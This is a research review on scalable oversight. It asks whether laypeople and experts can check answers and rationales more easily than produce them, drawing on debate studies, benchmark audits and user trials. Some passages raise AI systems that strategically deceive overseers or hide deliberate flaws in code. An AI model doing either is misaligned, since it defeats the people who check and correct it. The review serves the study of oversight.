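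Readers of *Debate update* suggested ways to deal with obfuscated arguments. One was to let the honest debater open a second debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. Barnes and Christiano agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that the expert's suspicion may only be a feeling that the approach is messy, which a judge can't check. Another suggestion was to make both sides write out their full arguments in advance, so that each could quote the other's unsupported statements. That works only when the argument is short enough to write out. The later prover-estimator protocol avoids obfuscation in theory, provided that the honest argument still holds despite a few small errors.

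Barnes and Christiano report that, as far as they can tell, someone could build a long argument with hard-to-find flaws for every physics question they were studying. They give no figures for how often judges accepted one, and they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Their demonstration is still enough to show that a layperson can't treat "the opposing expert found no specific error" as strong evidence that a long rationale is sound.

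### Whether evaluation is usually easier

People rely every day on work they could not have done themselves. Jan Leike bases the argument in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* largely on such cases. Football spectators who could never play professionally can tell who is winning, and buyers can compare two smartphones without being able to build either. Companies judge their employees in a small fraction of the time the work takes. Leike argues that if this gave no useful signal, promotions and dismissals would be close to random, and firms that skipped the effort would outcompete the rest. He allows for exceptions. Writing your signature is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is your signature, and nutritional supplements are often poor because buyers would need a laboratory to test them.

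John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks that most goods are more like the supplements than the smartphones. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he predicts that if he researched a random object in his house in depth, he would usually find it worse than he had realised, in ways he would gladly have paid to fix. Because buyers don't notice these faults, manufacturers have little reason to remove them. In the discussion below the essay, he gives the example of a desk and chair that put the neck at a slightly wrong angle. The sitter adjusts without thinking and feels sore hours later, with no obvious cause. Buyers can easily check that a chair has a back and no sharp edges, but Wentworth argues that the properties people can easily check usually don't include all the ones that matter to them. He expects the same problem with research that people delegate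 to AI.

Mark Xu, an alignment researcher, replied that he can tell that a bottle is watertight without any idea how to make one. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected that Wentworth was attacking the claim that checking is easy, when the actual claim is that checking is easier than producing. A hidden fault in a refrigerator counts against this second claim only if building a better refrigerator from scratch would be easier than noticing the fault.

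Wentworth answered that for a dangerous AI system, the comparison matters less than the hardest check. If safety depends on even one property that people can't verify, such as whether the system is strategically deceiving them, verifying the others doesn't make it safe to hand over the work. Xu thought this too absolute, because people can detect some forms of deception, and finding them gives evidence about how training is going and whether to change it.

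Wentworth's essay set out to describe Paul Christiano's view. Christiano didn't reply to it, and Xu said it misrepresented him. In a 2022 exchange with Wentworth, Christiano had argued that recognising good work can be difficult and still be much easier than producing it, as in mathematics, physics and computer science, even when nobody has stated the problem formally. He placed alignment research somewhere in the middle. Wentworth replied that evaluation is easy in those fields because they have precise and robust definitions of what they study, which alignment research still lacks.

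Leike adds that if alignment research were as hard to judge as to produce, human researchers would also struggle, because whoever found a solution couldn't convince anyone else that it worked. But people may also be convinced too easily, by arguments with flaws they can't see, as the students were by the proof of the converse.

The everyday examples on Leike's and Xu's side don't carry over well to a layperson checking a rationale, because they involve outcomes anyone can observe, such as whether a bottle leaks or who won a football match. A rationale for a diagnosis or a legal opinion comes with no such signal. Leike raises this himself as an open question, asking whether code is still easier to check than to write if the checker isn't allowed to run it. If the code might contain a deliberately hidden flaw, he thinks rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw. Wentworth's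 examples show that buyers miss a great deal, but not that the same buyers would do better without the product. A layperson who can't find the error in a rationale might not have answered the question correctly alone either, so Shah's comparison is the one to measure.

### Bounded checks

It may be more useful to ask which tasks are easy to check than whether evaluation is easier in general. Joe Carlsmith takes this approach in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, where he proposes first automating the parts of alignment research that are easier to evaluate, then using the results to help automate the more conceptual parts safely.

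Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, makes a similar distinction for university mathematics. Some kinds of oversight take little effort, and the student can finish the check in a limited number of steps without redoing the work. Others demand nearly as much competence as producing the work would. If an AI supplies the integral of a complicated function, a student who could never have found it can differentiate the answer in a few routine lines and see whether the original function comes back. If the AI supplies a model of how an epidemic spreads, the student has to judge whether the assumptions suit the disease, which requires knowing much of what the modeller knew.

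Osano concludes that students should delegate to AI only as much as they can independently verify, and should learn to do a kind of work themselves before handing it over. He compares AI with the pocket calculator, which did no lasting harm to university mathematics because students had already learned the basics and it could do only a narrow range of things. Generative AI produces plausible output at every level, and a novice can't tell where it stops being reliable. Osano argues from existing research on learning and presents no new data.

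It also describes a more pessimistic view, that students can't criticise a proof they couldn't have constructed. The Seldens' interviews suggest that this goes too far. By the end, seven of the eight students had rejected the argument for the converse, including at least five of the six who had failed to prove the theorem. But an interviewer prompted them, and only the two students who had proved the theorem themselves could say what the argument did prove.

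## What validators of expert-level tests have recorded

Before releasing an expert-level test, its makers have validators answer the questions to confirm that they are hard, and review the official answers to confirm that they are right. Both tasks produce figures relevant to comparing answering with checking, although the makers only wanted a good test.

### Laypeople answering GPQA questions with search

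GPQA is a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues introduced in November 2023. According to Steel.dev's *General reasoning benchmark*, an entry in an online register of AI tests, experts with PhDs in the relevant field scored 65%. Skilled non-experts scored 34%, even though they had unrestricted web access and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average.

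Blind guessing would score 25%. Suppose that a validator finds the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. The score is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. On this rough model, a score of 34% means that validators found the answer to about 12% of the questions with half an hour of searching. For the experts, *k* is 53%.

The experts' score rises nine points, to 74%, when mistakes they recognised in retrospect are discounted. To recognise a mistake, an expert has to review the question knowing the official answer, so the increase suggests that experts can confirm some answers they failed to produce. This evidence is weak, because an expert who simply deferred to the official answer would also seem to have recognised a mistake whenever that answer was right.

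GPQA tested laypeople only on answering questions with search. No non-expert judged a supplied rationale, so the data can't be used to calculate how many right answers a layperson would accept or how many wrong ones they would reject after reading one. The data can be used to calculate these rates for a non-expert who ignores the rationale, answers the question independently, and accepts the supplied answer only if it matches their own. This checker would accept 34% of right answers. If their wrong answers fall evenly on the three wrong options, they would also accept 22% of wrong ones, which is a third of the 66% of questions they get wrong.

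| Checker who answers alone and compares | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Correct verdicts when half the supplied answers are right | Right answers among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert | 34% | 78% | 56% | 61% |
| Expert | 65% | 88% | 77% | 85% |

Reading the rationale could raise or lower that 56%, but the GPQA data don't show which. The GPQA paper, as quoted in *Safetywashing* (2024), says the benchmark's difficulty "should enable realistic scalable oversight experiments", which test ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot fully judge. The GPQA scores are the baseline for such experiments, and by 2026 researchers were also measuring how well laypeople answer GPQA questions when they can see an AI's answer.

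### Experts reviewing rationales for Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions, from the submissions of nearly 1,000 specialists. The specialists submitted a short official answer and a detailed rationale with each question, so the reviewers had both. The reviewers held graduate degrees in the fields they reviewed.

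*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the project's paper published in *Nature*, describes how the organisers chose the questions. A question went forward only if several language models first tried it and failed. More than 70,000 attempts left about 13,000 questions. One to three reviewers then gave feedback on each question, and in a second round organisers and expert reviewers approved the ones to include.

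The filter is a reasonable way to find hard questions, but it also favours questions with wrong official answers, because a model that answers one correctly appears to have failed it. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong official answer and all of these passed the filter, they would number 3,500, or 27% of the 13,000 that went to reviewers. The 5% is invented, and some wrong official answers would match a model's wrong answer and be filtered out, but the example shows how a small error rate among submissions can become a large one among the questions sent to reviewers, who then had to catch the errors.

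Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report in *Humanity's Last Exam* that reviewers did not have to verify a rationale fully if that would take more than five minutes. This is understandable, because one half-hour review of each of the 13,000 questions would take 6,500 hours. But for many questions, approval means only that the answer and rationale looked sound to an expert who had not worked through them.

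The *Nature* article describes the answers as "easily verifiable" in the sense that an automatic grader can easily compare a model's answer with the official one. The phrase does not imply that five minutes was enough to check whether the official answer is true, which may take a specialist hours.

### Why audits of the same exam disagree

In 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It found that 29% (± 3.7 percentage points) of the official answers conflicted with published research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis.

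Phan and colleagues found lower rates of disagreement than FutureHouse. After two rounds of auditing, each on a sample of 200 questions, they estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the official answers across all subjects. Their later check of biology, chemistry and health questions gave 18%. They attribute much of the gap with FutureHouse to how many reviewers must dissent before an answer counts as disputed. If one dissenting reviewer is enough, their 18% rises to 25%.

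A hypothetical example shows how much this rule matters. Suppose 20% of answers are wrong and two reviewers judge every answer independently. Each reviewer objects to 70% of the wrong answers and mistakenly objects to 5% of the right ones. Counting every answer that draws at least one objection gives an error rate of 26%, while counting only those that both reviewers object to gives 10%. The first figure overstates the true rate because it includes false alarms, and the second understates it because it leaves out errors that only one reviewer noticed.

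The rule change accounts for seven of the 11 points between 18% and 29%, and the remaining four are close to FutureHouse's margin of error. Other differences may also contribute. An answer can conflict with a published paper without experts disagreeing about it, since papers can be wrong and experts may not have read them. The exam's makers also included health questions and invited corrections after its release, so the two teams may have judged different items.

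*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a stricter audit of all 2,500 questions done at Alibaba, reported a far higher failure rate. Outside specialists judged the question, answer and rationale separately, and several AI models attempted each question eight times. Internal experts passed an item only if both the question and the answer seemed free of problems. Only 668 items (27%) passed as released. Two expert teams then independently proposed repairs for the items that seemed fixable, and 1,143 more passed after revision.

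| Auditors | Questions | What counted against a question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues | All subjects | Experts disagreed with the answer | 15.4% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts disagreed with the answer | 18% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | A single reviewer disagreed | 25% |
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | Published research conflicted with the answer | 29% |
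| Zhai and colleagues | All subjects | The item did not pass unchanged | 73% |

The 73% includes questions with a missing assumption or garbled notation, and items that the auditors could not settle, so it is not the share of answers that are wrong. Still, AI models scored 30 to 40 points higher on items where the auditors had found the question or official answer wrong and repaired it, which suggests that the original exam marked many correct answers wrong. That evidence is partly circular, because the auditors had used models' answers to help find and repair the faults.

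The auditors could not establish whether the remaining 689 items (28%) were valid, even though they had the official answer, usually a rationale, and help from specialists and several AI models. These items are the most informative about checking. Some needed expertise the team lacked, some involved unresolved disagreement among experts, and some came from subjects without firm standards of correctness. A layperson with a search engine would be unlikely to settle many of them.

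None of these audits measures how well the original reviewers checked answers, because the audits cover only the questions that the reviewers let through. Calculating the share of wrong answers that the reviewers rejected would require knowing how many wrong answers they received.

### Experts auditing disputed verdicts in DeepFact

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) followed the same experts from unaided work to checking. The experts worked on claims from deep research reports, which are long literature surveys that AI systems write after searching the web. They were PhD students in fields such as public health and control theory. Each had published as first author on the topics of their reports and chose the three reports they felt most confident judging.

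The experts judged whether the literature supports a claim. In the first round, they researched the claims and gave verdicts without seeing an AI verdict. This counts as answering unaided, although the claims came from an AI. In three later rounds, an AI agent gave a verdict on each claim, with a rationale citing evidence. Where the agent disagreed with the current verdict, the expert decided which was better supported. The agents were stronger in each successive round, but the experts weren't told how good any of them was, only that both they and the agents would sometimes be wrong.

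To measure accuracy, Huang and colleagues hid 143 claims with known verdicts among the rest. They made 120 of these false by introducing errors into real sentences, such as reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. The experts judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly when working alone. After the three audits, the figures were 80.4%, 85.3% and 90.9%.

The opening score is weaker than it looks, because calling every hidden claim unsupported would have scored 84%. The experts made 56 mistakes, and only 23 of the hidden claims were true, so at least 33 of the mistakes were false claims that they accepted. Part of the later gain could therefore come from the experts growing more suspicious in general, but not all of it, because the final score is higher than 84%.

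Huang and colleagues also give a breakdown of right and wrong verdicts whose totals match those of the first audit. Converted into numbers of claims, it shows how the experts handled disputes:

| Before the audit | Claims | Expert right after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Expert and agent both right | 64 | 64 |
| Expert wrong, agent right | 40 | 32 |
| Expert right, agent wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Expert and agent both wrong | 16 | 0 |

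The experts and the agent disagreed on 63 claims. The experts accepted 80% of the agent's right challenges and rejected 83% of its wrong ones, so they were good at telling right challenges from wrong ones. They changed four correct verdicts to wrong ones because they relied too much on the agent. They scored 80.4% after the audit, higher than the 73% they would have scored by copying the agent. In few of the results described so far, people scored higher than they would have by always accepting the answer they were given.

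Checking by dispute finds an error only when the expert and the agent disagree. When both made the same mistake, nothing prompted another look, and all 16 of these mistakes went uncorrected (last row).

By the third audit, accepting the agent's proposals unchecked may have been almost as good as checking them. The last agent agreed with 87.2% of the verdicts in the finished test set. This is an imperfect measure of its accuracy, because the experts had already accepted some of its proposals into those verdicts. But it suggests the experts had much less room to improve on the agent than in the first audit.

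### Time, second looks and evidence

DeepFact had no group that rechecked the claims without an agent, so the agents' evidence is only one possible reason for the rise from 60.8% to 90.9%.

Extra time is another possible explanation for the gain. The opening round took 65.5% of all the expert hours, and the three audits took the other 34.5%. The first audit took about a third as long as the opening round and produced two thirds of the total gain, halving the number of mistakes on hidden claims from 56 to 28. A third more time spread evenly over all the claims seems unlikely to have done as much, but the experts spent it on the disputed claims, where mistakes were more common.

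The experts may also have benefited from looking at claims twice. In a pilot, Huang and colleagues saw annotators' attention fade over long sessions, and a tired expert who returns to a claim later may notice what they missed. The pattern in the disputes doesn't rule this out, because a careful second look would also lead experts to correct their wrong verdicts and keep their right ones, even if they ignored the agent's rationale and used its disagreement only to decide which claims to recheck.

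Huang and colleagues reran the process on their data, sending only some of the disputes to an expert. With a quarter of the disputes audited in each round, accuracy reached 66.4% after the first round and 76.2% after the third. With all of them audited, it reached 80.4% and 90.9%. More auditing improved accuracy, but each audited dispute received more time, a second look and new evidence together, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

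Some evidence for the agents' rationales comes from a version without people, in which Huang and colleagues had AI agents audit one another. A weaker agent auditing a stronger one ended up about as accurate as a stronger agent auditing a weaker one. The researchers conclude that the available evidence limited the result more than the auditor's skill did. If the same is true of experts, better agents would improve their verdicts by finding better sources. To test this with people, a study would need to show one group the agent's verdict with its evidence, another only a note that someone disagrees, and a third only a request to look again.

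The experts also worked faster in the audits. Per claim that needed work, they averaged about 55% as much time in the first audit as in the opening round, and about 30% as much in later audits. They knew the reports better by then, so having an answer to check doesn't explain all of the reduction.

### BrowseComp and answers that are easy to confirm

A search engine gives the checker little help with many of the exam questions, but OpenAI designed BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions published in 2025, so that searching would help the checker a great deal. *LakeQA* (2026) reports that each question writer started from a known fact and added conditions until that fact was the only answer.

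Suppose a question writer starts from a little-known stone bridge and asks which bridge lost an arch in a 1950s flood, appears on a postage stamp, and had an architect who also designed a lighthouse. Someone working unaided might have to go through hundreds of bridges, while someone given the name can look up all three details in a few minutes without knowing any engineering. The name works much like a certificate in complexity theory.

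The question writers had to make sure that up to five simple searches did not reveal the answer and that leading AI models failed to find it. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that they also made sure another person could not answer the question correctly within ten minutes. If someone could, according to *LakeQA*, the writer made the question harder. These tests confirm that the answers are hard to find quickly. The writers were also required to make the answers easy to verify, but the ten-minute test does not measure how accurately people confirm them.

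A check can still go wrong here. The three lookups show that the bridge fits the description, but not that it is the only one that does. The checker has to trust the writer for that, and the writer may not know of every bridge. A more practical danger is an answer that meets only some of the conditions. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean test built on the same principle, lists this as one reason AI models fail. A checker who confirms the flood and the architect but skips the stamp will accept a bridge that fails only on the stamp.

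BrowseComp shows that people can write many questions whose answers are much harder to find than to confirm. It can't show how common such questions are among those people bring to an expert, because its writers rejected every other kind. Some expert advice, such as whether a patient should have an operation, can't be confirmed by checking three facts.

### Comparing answering with checking across the tests

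The 34% for answering in GPQA and the 90.9% for checking in DeepFact come from different people, questions and scoring methods, and the makers chose their questions differently. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that checking beats answering by a wide margin.

Choosing questions that testers fail lowers the testers' scores. If any layperson has an even chance on each question in a pool, and the makers keep only the questions that one tester got wrong, that tester scores 0% on the final set, but a second tester would score 50%. No real test is this extreme, but GPQA's question writers did aim for questions that people could not answer by searching, and BrowseComp's ten-minute rule directly selects questions that people failed. Low scores on such questions do not imply that search is of little use to laypeople on ordinary ones.

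The test makers also assigned people to answer or check by expertise and convenience, not at random. GPQA's non-experts only answered, and the reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam picked submissions from their own fields. In DeepFact, the same people did both tasks, which removes differences in ability, but they always answered before checking. A fair comparison would give laypeople the same questions and randomly choose who sees a supplied answer.

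These records support narrower conclusions. They show that a layperson's unaided answer to a hard science question may be little better than a guess, so a supplied answer could help a lot. They also show that a quick expert review of a rationale lets many doubtful answers through, and that experts judge much better when someone presents evidence against their verdict.

Laypeople may not benefit in the same way. Huang and colleagues found in their pilot that even a small mismatch in expertise made checking slower and less reliable. Someone with PhD-level training in one branch of language-model research struggled with a report on another. When two people annotated the same claims, the one with less relevant expertise often deferred to the other, which raised agreement without improving accuracy. A layperson checking an expert's rationale knows much less about the field than these annotators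 did, and so has more reason to defer.

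## Trials of searching alone against searching with an answer in hand

None of these test makers gave the same questions to two groups of laypeople, one with a supplied answer and one without. The main experiment by Recchia and colleagues comes closest. In it, 106 people each spent about 16 hours checking an AI's answers with a search engine, and another ten searched with no answer to check. Every group averaged 73% or 74%, slightly below the 75% that anyone could have scored by copying the AI.

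### Checking 48 answers with a search engine

The 106 participants were freelancers in the United Kingdom who had already completed a short version of the task. Over several weeks, each of them answered 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Experts helped to write or reword the questions so that nobody could find an answer by pasting the question into a search engine. Each question had four steps:

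1. The participant read the question and moved a slider to show how likely each option seemed.
2. They read GPT-4's answer and rationale, knowing that its answers were usually but not always right, and moved the slider again.
3. They searched the web for about 20 minutes while recording their screen. They were not allowed to use AI.
4. They moved the slider a last time. The verdict counted as correct if they gave the right option more than 50%.

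GPT-4 had answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly, which is where the always-accept score of 75% comes from.

A randomly chosen half of the participants also saw, with each answer, six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check it. One Lojban item, for example, asked for the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The two options differed in a single word, *klaku* or *krixa*. GPT-4 chose *klaku* on the grounds that it means "cry" and *krixa* means "scream", and its first two research questions asked what each word means.

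| Group | People | Average score | Standard deviation | Rough 95% interval for the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer, then search | about 53 | 74% | 4 points | 73–75% |
| AI answer and research questions, then search | about 53 | 73% | 6 points | 71–75% |
| Search alone | 10 | 73% | 12 points | 64–82% |

The research questions did not improve accuracy. In the first wave of the experiment, with 67 people, those who saw the questions did slightly worse than those who didn't (72% against 74%). In the second wave, with 39 people, there was no clear difference. This may be partly because the questions weren't very good. Recchia and colleagues asked experts to rate the ones that accompanied GPT-4's 12 wrong answers. On average, the experts thought only 39% of these were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, rising to 55% for those GPT-4 had labelled high priority.

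Searching probably raised the ten unaided searchers' score by around 20 points, since participants in these experiments did only slightly better than chance without search or AI. The rough model applied to GPQA earlier assumes that people find some answers and guess the rest. Under that model, a score of 73% on two-option questions means finding the answer to 46% of them, compared with about 12% for GPQA's non-experts.

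The two-option format probably accounts for some of that difference, because the options can show a searcher what to look up. In the funeral example, the answer clearly depends on *klaku* and *krixa*. One screen recording shows a participant typing both words into Google and finding a dictionary entry that defines *krixa* as crying out, yelling or howling. Someone checking GPT-4's answer would run the same search, so having the answer saves them very little work.

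### Why deference would give scores near 75%

If every participant had accepted every answer, they would all have scored 75%, with a standard deviation of zero. The group given only the AI's answers averaged 74%, with a standard deviation of about two questions out of 48.

That is less variation than chance would produce if people were judging independently. If each person independently had a 74% chance of getting each question right, the standard deviation would be about six points. Scores vary less when people get the same questions right and wrong, as they would if they all followed one source. They also vary less when some questions are much easier than others, so the narrow spread doesn't prove deference. But the unaided searchers faced the same mix of easy and hard questions, and their standard deviation was 12 points.

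Checkers don't have to defer completely to produce these numbers. A hypothetical checker who accepts 93% of right answers and rejects 17% of wrong ones would overrule GPT-4 four or five times in 48 questions, correcting about two of its 12 mistakes and rejecting two or three of its 36 right answers. The checker's expected score would be 74%, and scores in a group of such checkers would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about four points. Each would have spent 16 hours searching, for at least $840 in pay from the researchers, and their verdicts would be no more accurate than if they had copied GPT-4's answers.

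People who ignored the AI and did their own research could also have averaged 74%, since the unaided searchers scored almost the same. The slider readings are better evidence of what participants were doing.

### Growing more confident in wrong answers

Participants moved their sliders towards GPT-4's answer when they read it. After searching, they moved them further towards it on average, even on questions GPT-4 had got wrong. They showed some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, as the factor by which their odds on GPT-4's answer had grown by the end was about twice as large when it was right as when it was wrong.

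Participants' written explanations suggest how this happened. Many took a lack of contradiction as support for the AI's answer. One participant, who followed all the research questions for a surgery item and found nothing that contradicted the AI, wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Another checked whether the answer to each research question agreed with the AI and found that it did. The same kind of check would not have exposed the wrong rationale about the melting ice cube.

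This reasoning makes sense in a single case. Suppose a search turns up a contradiction for 30% of the AI's wrong answers and none of its right ones. Someone who starts out 75% confident that an answer is right and finds no contradiction should become 81% confident, though the answer will sometimes still be wrong.

Across all the wrong answers, though, average confidence should fall. In this example, the searcher's confidence drops to zero for the 30% of wrong answers they catch and rises to 81% for the rest, an average of 57%. The rise in average confidence that Recchia and colleagues observed therefore suggests that people gave too much weight to weak support or missed the contradictions they came across. Some of the rise could also come from people having been too cautious when they first read the answer. The researchers attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for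 and favour evidence for what one already believes.

Paying for accuracy did not remove the effect. In the first wave, participants earned a flat $17.50 per question. In the second, the researchers added $15 for each correct answer and made clear that participants could search for more than 20 minutes. Few did, and participants' confidence in the AI's wrong answers still rose after they searched.

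Search can also mislead people when no AI is involved. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) describes five earlier experiments by Aslett and colleagues on false news articles. Searching online to evaluate an article made people 18–22% more likely to rate a false or misleading one as true. The unaided searchers in the Lojban and law experiment may therefore have convinced themselves of wrong answers too, although nobody had given them one to start from.

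### How much ten people can show

The ten unaided searchers averaged 73%, with a standard deviation of 12 points and a standard error of 3.8. For a group this small, the 95% interval extends about 2.3 standard errors either way, so the true average for such people could plausibly lie anywhere from 64% to 82%. Given the results for the group that saw only the AI's answer, the supplied answer might have lowered accuracy by eight points or raised it by ten. With spreads like these, an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference would require about 50 people in each group.

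The two groups' scores differed more strikingly in spread than in average. Two of the ten unaided searchers got 43 and 42 of the 48 questions right (89.6% and 87.5%), better than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. Two others got 24 and 28 right (50% and 58.3%), worse than 98% of the people who had seen the answers. These four account for nearly all of the unaided group's spread, and the other six averaged about 74%. If the ten had been a random sample of all 116 people, and the AI's answers had made no difference, the chance that both top scorers would be among the ten would be less than 1%. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the pattern was noticed before it was tested.

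One explanation is that the AI's answers pulled everyone's scores towards 75%. A weak searcher who would have got 24 questions right alone gains 12 by copying the AI, while a strong searcher who would have got 43 right loses seven. If so, a supplied answer could considerably lower the best searchers' scores without changing the average. This is still a guess, because no participant did the task both ways.

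The ten were also not part of the randomised experiment. Recchia and colleagues recruited them separately as a reference point, hadn't registered the comparison in advance, and describe it as exploratory. If the ten were unusually keen or able, the comparison would understate the value of the AI's answers. Less seriously, at least one person in the main experiment passed the work on to somebody else, and not everyone was a layperson on every question. Of all 116 people, 16 reported professional experience or advanced study in medicine and 10 in law.

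A larger limit is that the tie depends on how accurate the supplied answers were. They came from a June 2023 version of GPT-4, which was about as accurate on these questions as a person with a search engine. With today's much stronger models, it may be more useful to compare checking the answer with accepting it unchecked.

The experiment also can't show whether a supplied answer saves time, because both aided and unaided participants were supposed to search for about 20 minutes. In the first wave, people who decided early had to spend the remaining minutes checking other claims in the AI's answer.

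### An AI search tool against a search engine

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised comparison of time savings. Ninety people recruited online chose between pairs of cars for a delivery business. The better car had more cargo space for its length, with the seats folded down. Some participants used an ordinary search engine, and the others used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that replied to each query in plain language.

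The first four pairs were easy for the AI. The researchers chose the fifth because it included a Toyota 4Runner, for which the AI tended to give the cargo space with the seats up. This mistake made the roomier car look like the smaller one.

| | Search engine | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Correct choices, four easy pairs | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Correct choices, fifth pair | 93% | 47% |

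The AI tool halved the time. On the easy pairs, the three-point difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. On the fifth pair, people were about half as accurate with the AI tool as with a search engine.

Of the 51 people with the AI tool, 24 (47%) received correct information, and all of them chose correctly. The other 27 received a wrong answer, and all of them chose wrongly. The group therefore accepted every answer, right or wrong. Nobody who received a wrong answer queried a measurement again, even though the figure for the 4Runner was implausibly small for such a large car.

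Most of the people who got a wrong answer from a single query had pasted in the whole question, while those who got a right answer had usually reworded it. Eleven people made four or more queries, enough to ask for the cargo space and length of each car separately, and all eleven chose correctly. They had used the AI to look up facts and then worked out the answer themselves, which is closer to answering unaided than to checking.

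How bad this is depends on how often people meet questions like the fifth one. If the three-point lead on easy pairs is real, about one such question in 16 would be enough to cancel it. But the fifth pair was a single example the researchers picked because the AI got it wrong, and it came after four that had probably gone well. It doesn't show how often the tool misleads people in ordinary use.

Unlike the freelancers, the AI group in the study by Spatharioti and colleagues also had no search engine, so it could check the tool only by asking it again or using common sense. The result therefore shows what can happen when an AI's answer replaces a search, but it is weaker evidence about searching with an answer in hand. The questions also required no expert knowledge, and laypeople got more than 90% right with an ordinary search engine.

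In a second experiment, 120 people used an AI tool to make three choices, the last again between a difficult pair. For some of them, the tool coloured a number red when the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. On the difficult pair, 26% of people with no colouring chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw low-confidence numbers in red and 58% of those who also saw high-confidence numbers in green. The colours helped mainly by prompting people to ask the tool again. Among people who began by asking for the full comparison, 15 of 31 with colouring made a useful follow-up query, compared with 2 of 19 without it.

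So people can catch errors when they are shown where to look. But the experiment was designed to make this easier: the wrong number came with low confidence, and later queries returned the right one. An AI that is confident and wrong would colour its mistake green, marking it as high confidence. Even with this help, more than 40% of participants chose the wrong car.

### Harder questions and better models

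A supplied answer can help more on expert-level questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had only the internet with novices who could also use language models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The tasks came from eight sets of difficult biology problems, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Novices with the models were about four times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9).

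Few two-option tests could show a gain of that size, because people who guess already get half the questions right. Many of these biology questions listed four to ten statements and asked people to pick exactly the true ones. With five statements, a blind guess has a 1 in 32 chance of being right. Rejecting a wrong answer also helps less on these questions, as on any with more than two possible answers.

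The novices with AI scored higher than the experts on three of the four problem sets that experts had also taken. The experts couldn't use AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this doesn't mean that the novices understood the biology better.

Novices with AI help did far better than those who searched alone, but the models working alone often did better still. Zhang, Knight and colleagues think that people were not using the models as effectively as they could. In some cases, novices may also have overruled good answers or chosen badly between conflicting ones. The freelancers with GPT-4 also scored slightly below GPT-4 alone. They did no better than unaided searchers because GPT-4 itself was only two points more accurate than those searchers.

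This study has weaknesses too. Only ten people did the multiple-choice and written tasks, alternating between working with and without AI, and a few of them found some of the published test questions online. The other 47 participants worked on coding tasks, usually just one each. The novices with AI could also question several models for hours, so the fourfold gain reflects much more than reading and checking one answer.

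### Other trials with an unaided group

A 2024 experiment on medical questions by Kim and colleagues, summarised by Yazan and colleagues, found the opposite. People with an AI scored lower than people without it and checked facts much less often, even though they could consult other sources. Those who searched the web agreed with the AI less blindly and were more accurate. Having an answer may limit the benefit of a search engine by making people less likely to use it.

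For everyday purchases, the two methods seem to work about equally well. In NIM's *How Generative AI Is Transforming Consumer Decision Making*, 1,503 Americans had to find the best of three smartphones or theme parks. The researchers randomly assigned them ChatGPT or Google as their main tool and let them visit other websites. Yazan and colleagues report that the ChatGPT users visited fewer sites than the Google users and did no worse.

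Yazan and colleagues also ran their own experiment, with 199 people and six four-option questions. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was right half the time, and a browser extension recorded which pages people opened. The number of other AI sources people consulted predicted their accuracy, but the number of ordinary web pages they visited did not. The link between AI sources and accuracy was no longer significant among only the questions where the chatbot was wrong.

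Searching may still be useful despite this result. Participants chose when to search, and they were more likely to do so when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot. If people search most on the questions they find hardest, searching can look ineffective even when it helps. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show how these people would have done by searching alone.

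A group that searches without a supplied answer is becoming harder to create. Search engines now put AI summaries above their results, so someone meant to be working unaided may read a supplied answer before opening any page. Zhang, Knight and colleagues told their internet-only participants to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the summaries, but could not rule out that some used AI elsewhere. In an eight-week laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the researchers provided the laptops and phones and used firewalls to block every AI tool they knew of. Any AI answers that the unaided group still sees will make the two groups look more alike than they should.

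## Which parts of a supplied answer help: verdict, reasoning or evidence

The freelancers who checked GPT-4's answers received a verdict and reasoning together, so their results can't show which of the two influenced them. A supplied answer can also include evidence from outside the AI, such as quotations from web pages. Jain and colleagues illustrate the three parts with a sentence about vitamin C in strawberries. Their AI fact-checker's verdict is that the sentence is accurate. Its evidence includes a web page that gives an adult's daily need as 40 mg and a food database that lists 58.8 mg in 100 grams of strawberries. Its reasoning connects the two figures.

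Several experiments have given the verdict, reasoning or evidence to different groups of people. Most use fact-checking tasks, in which even the people who get no help are judging whether a statement is true. These experiments therefore compare kinds of help for a checker, and don't show whether checking gives better results than answering unaided.

### Explanations that let people verify an answer

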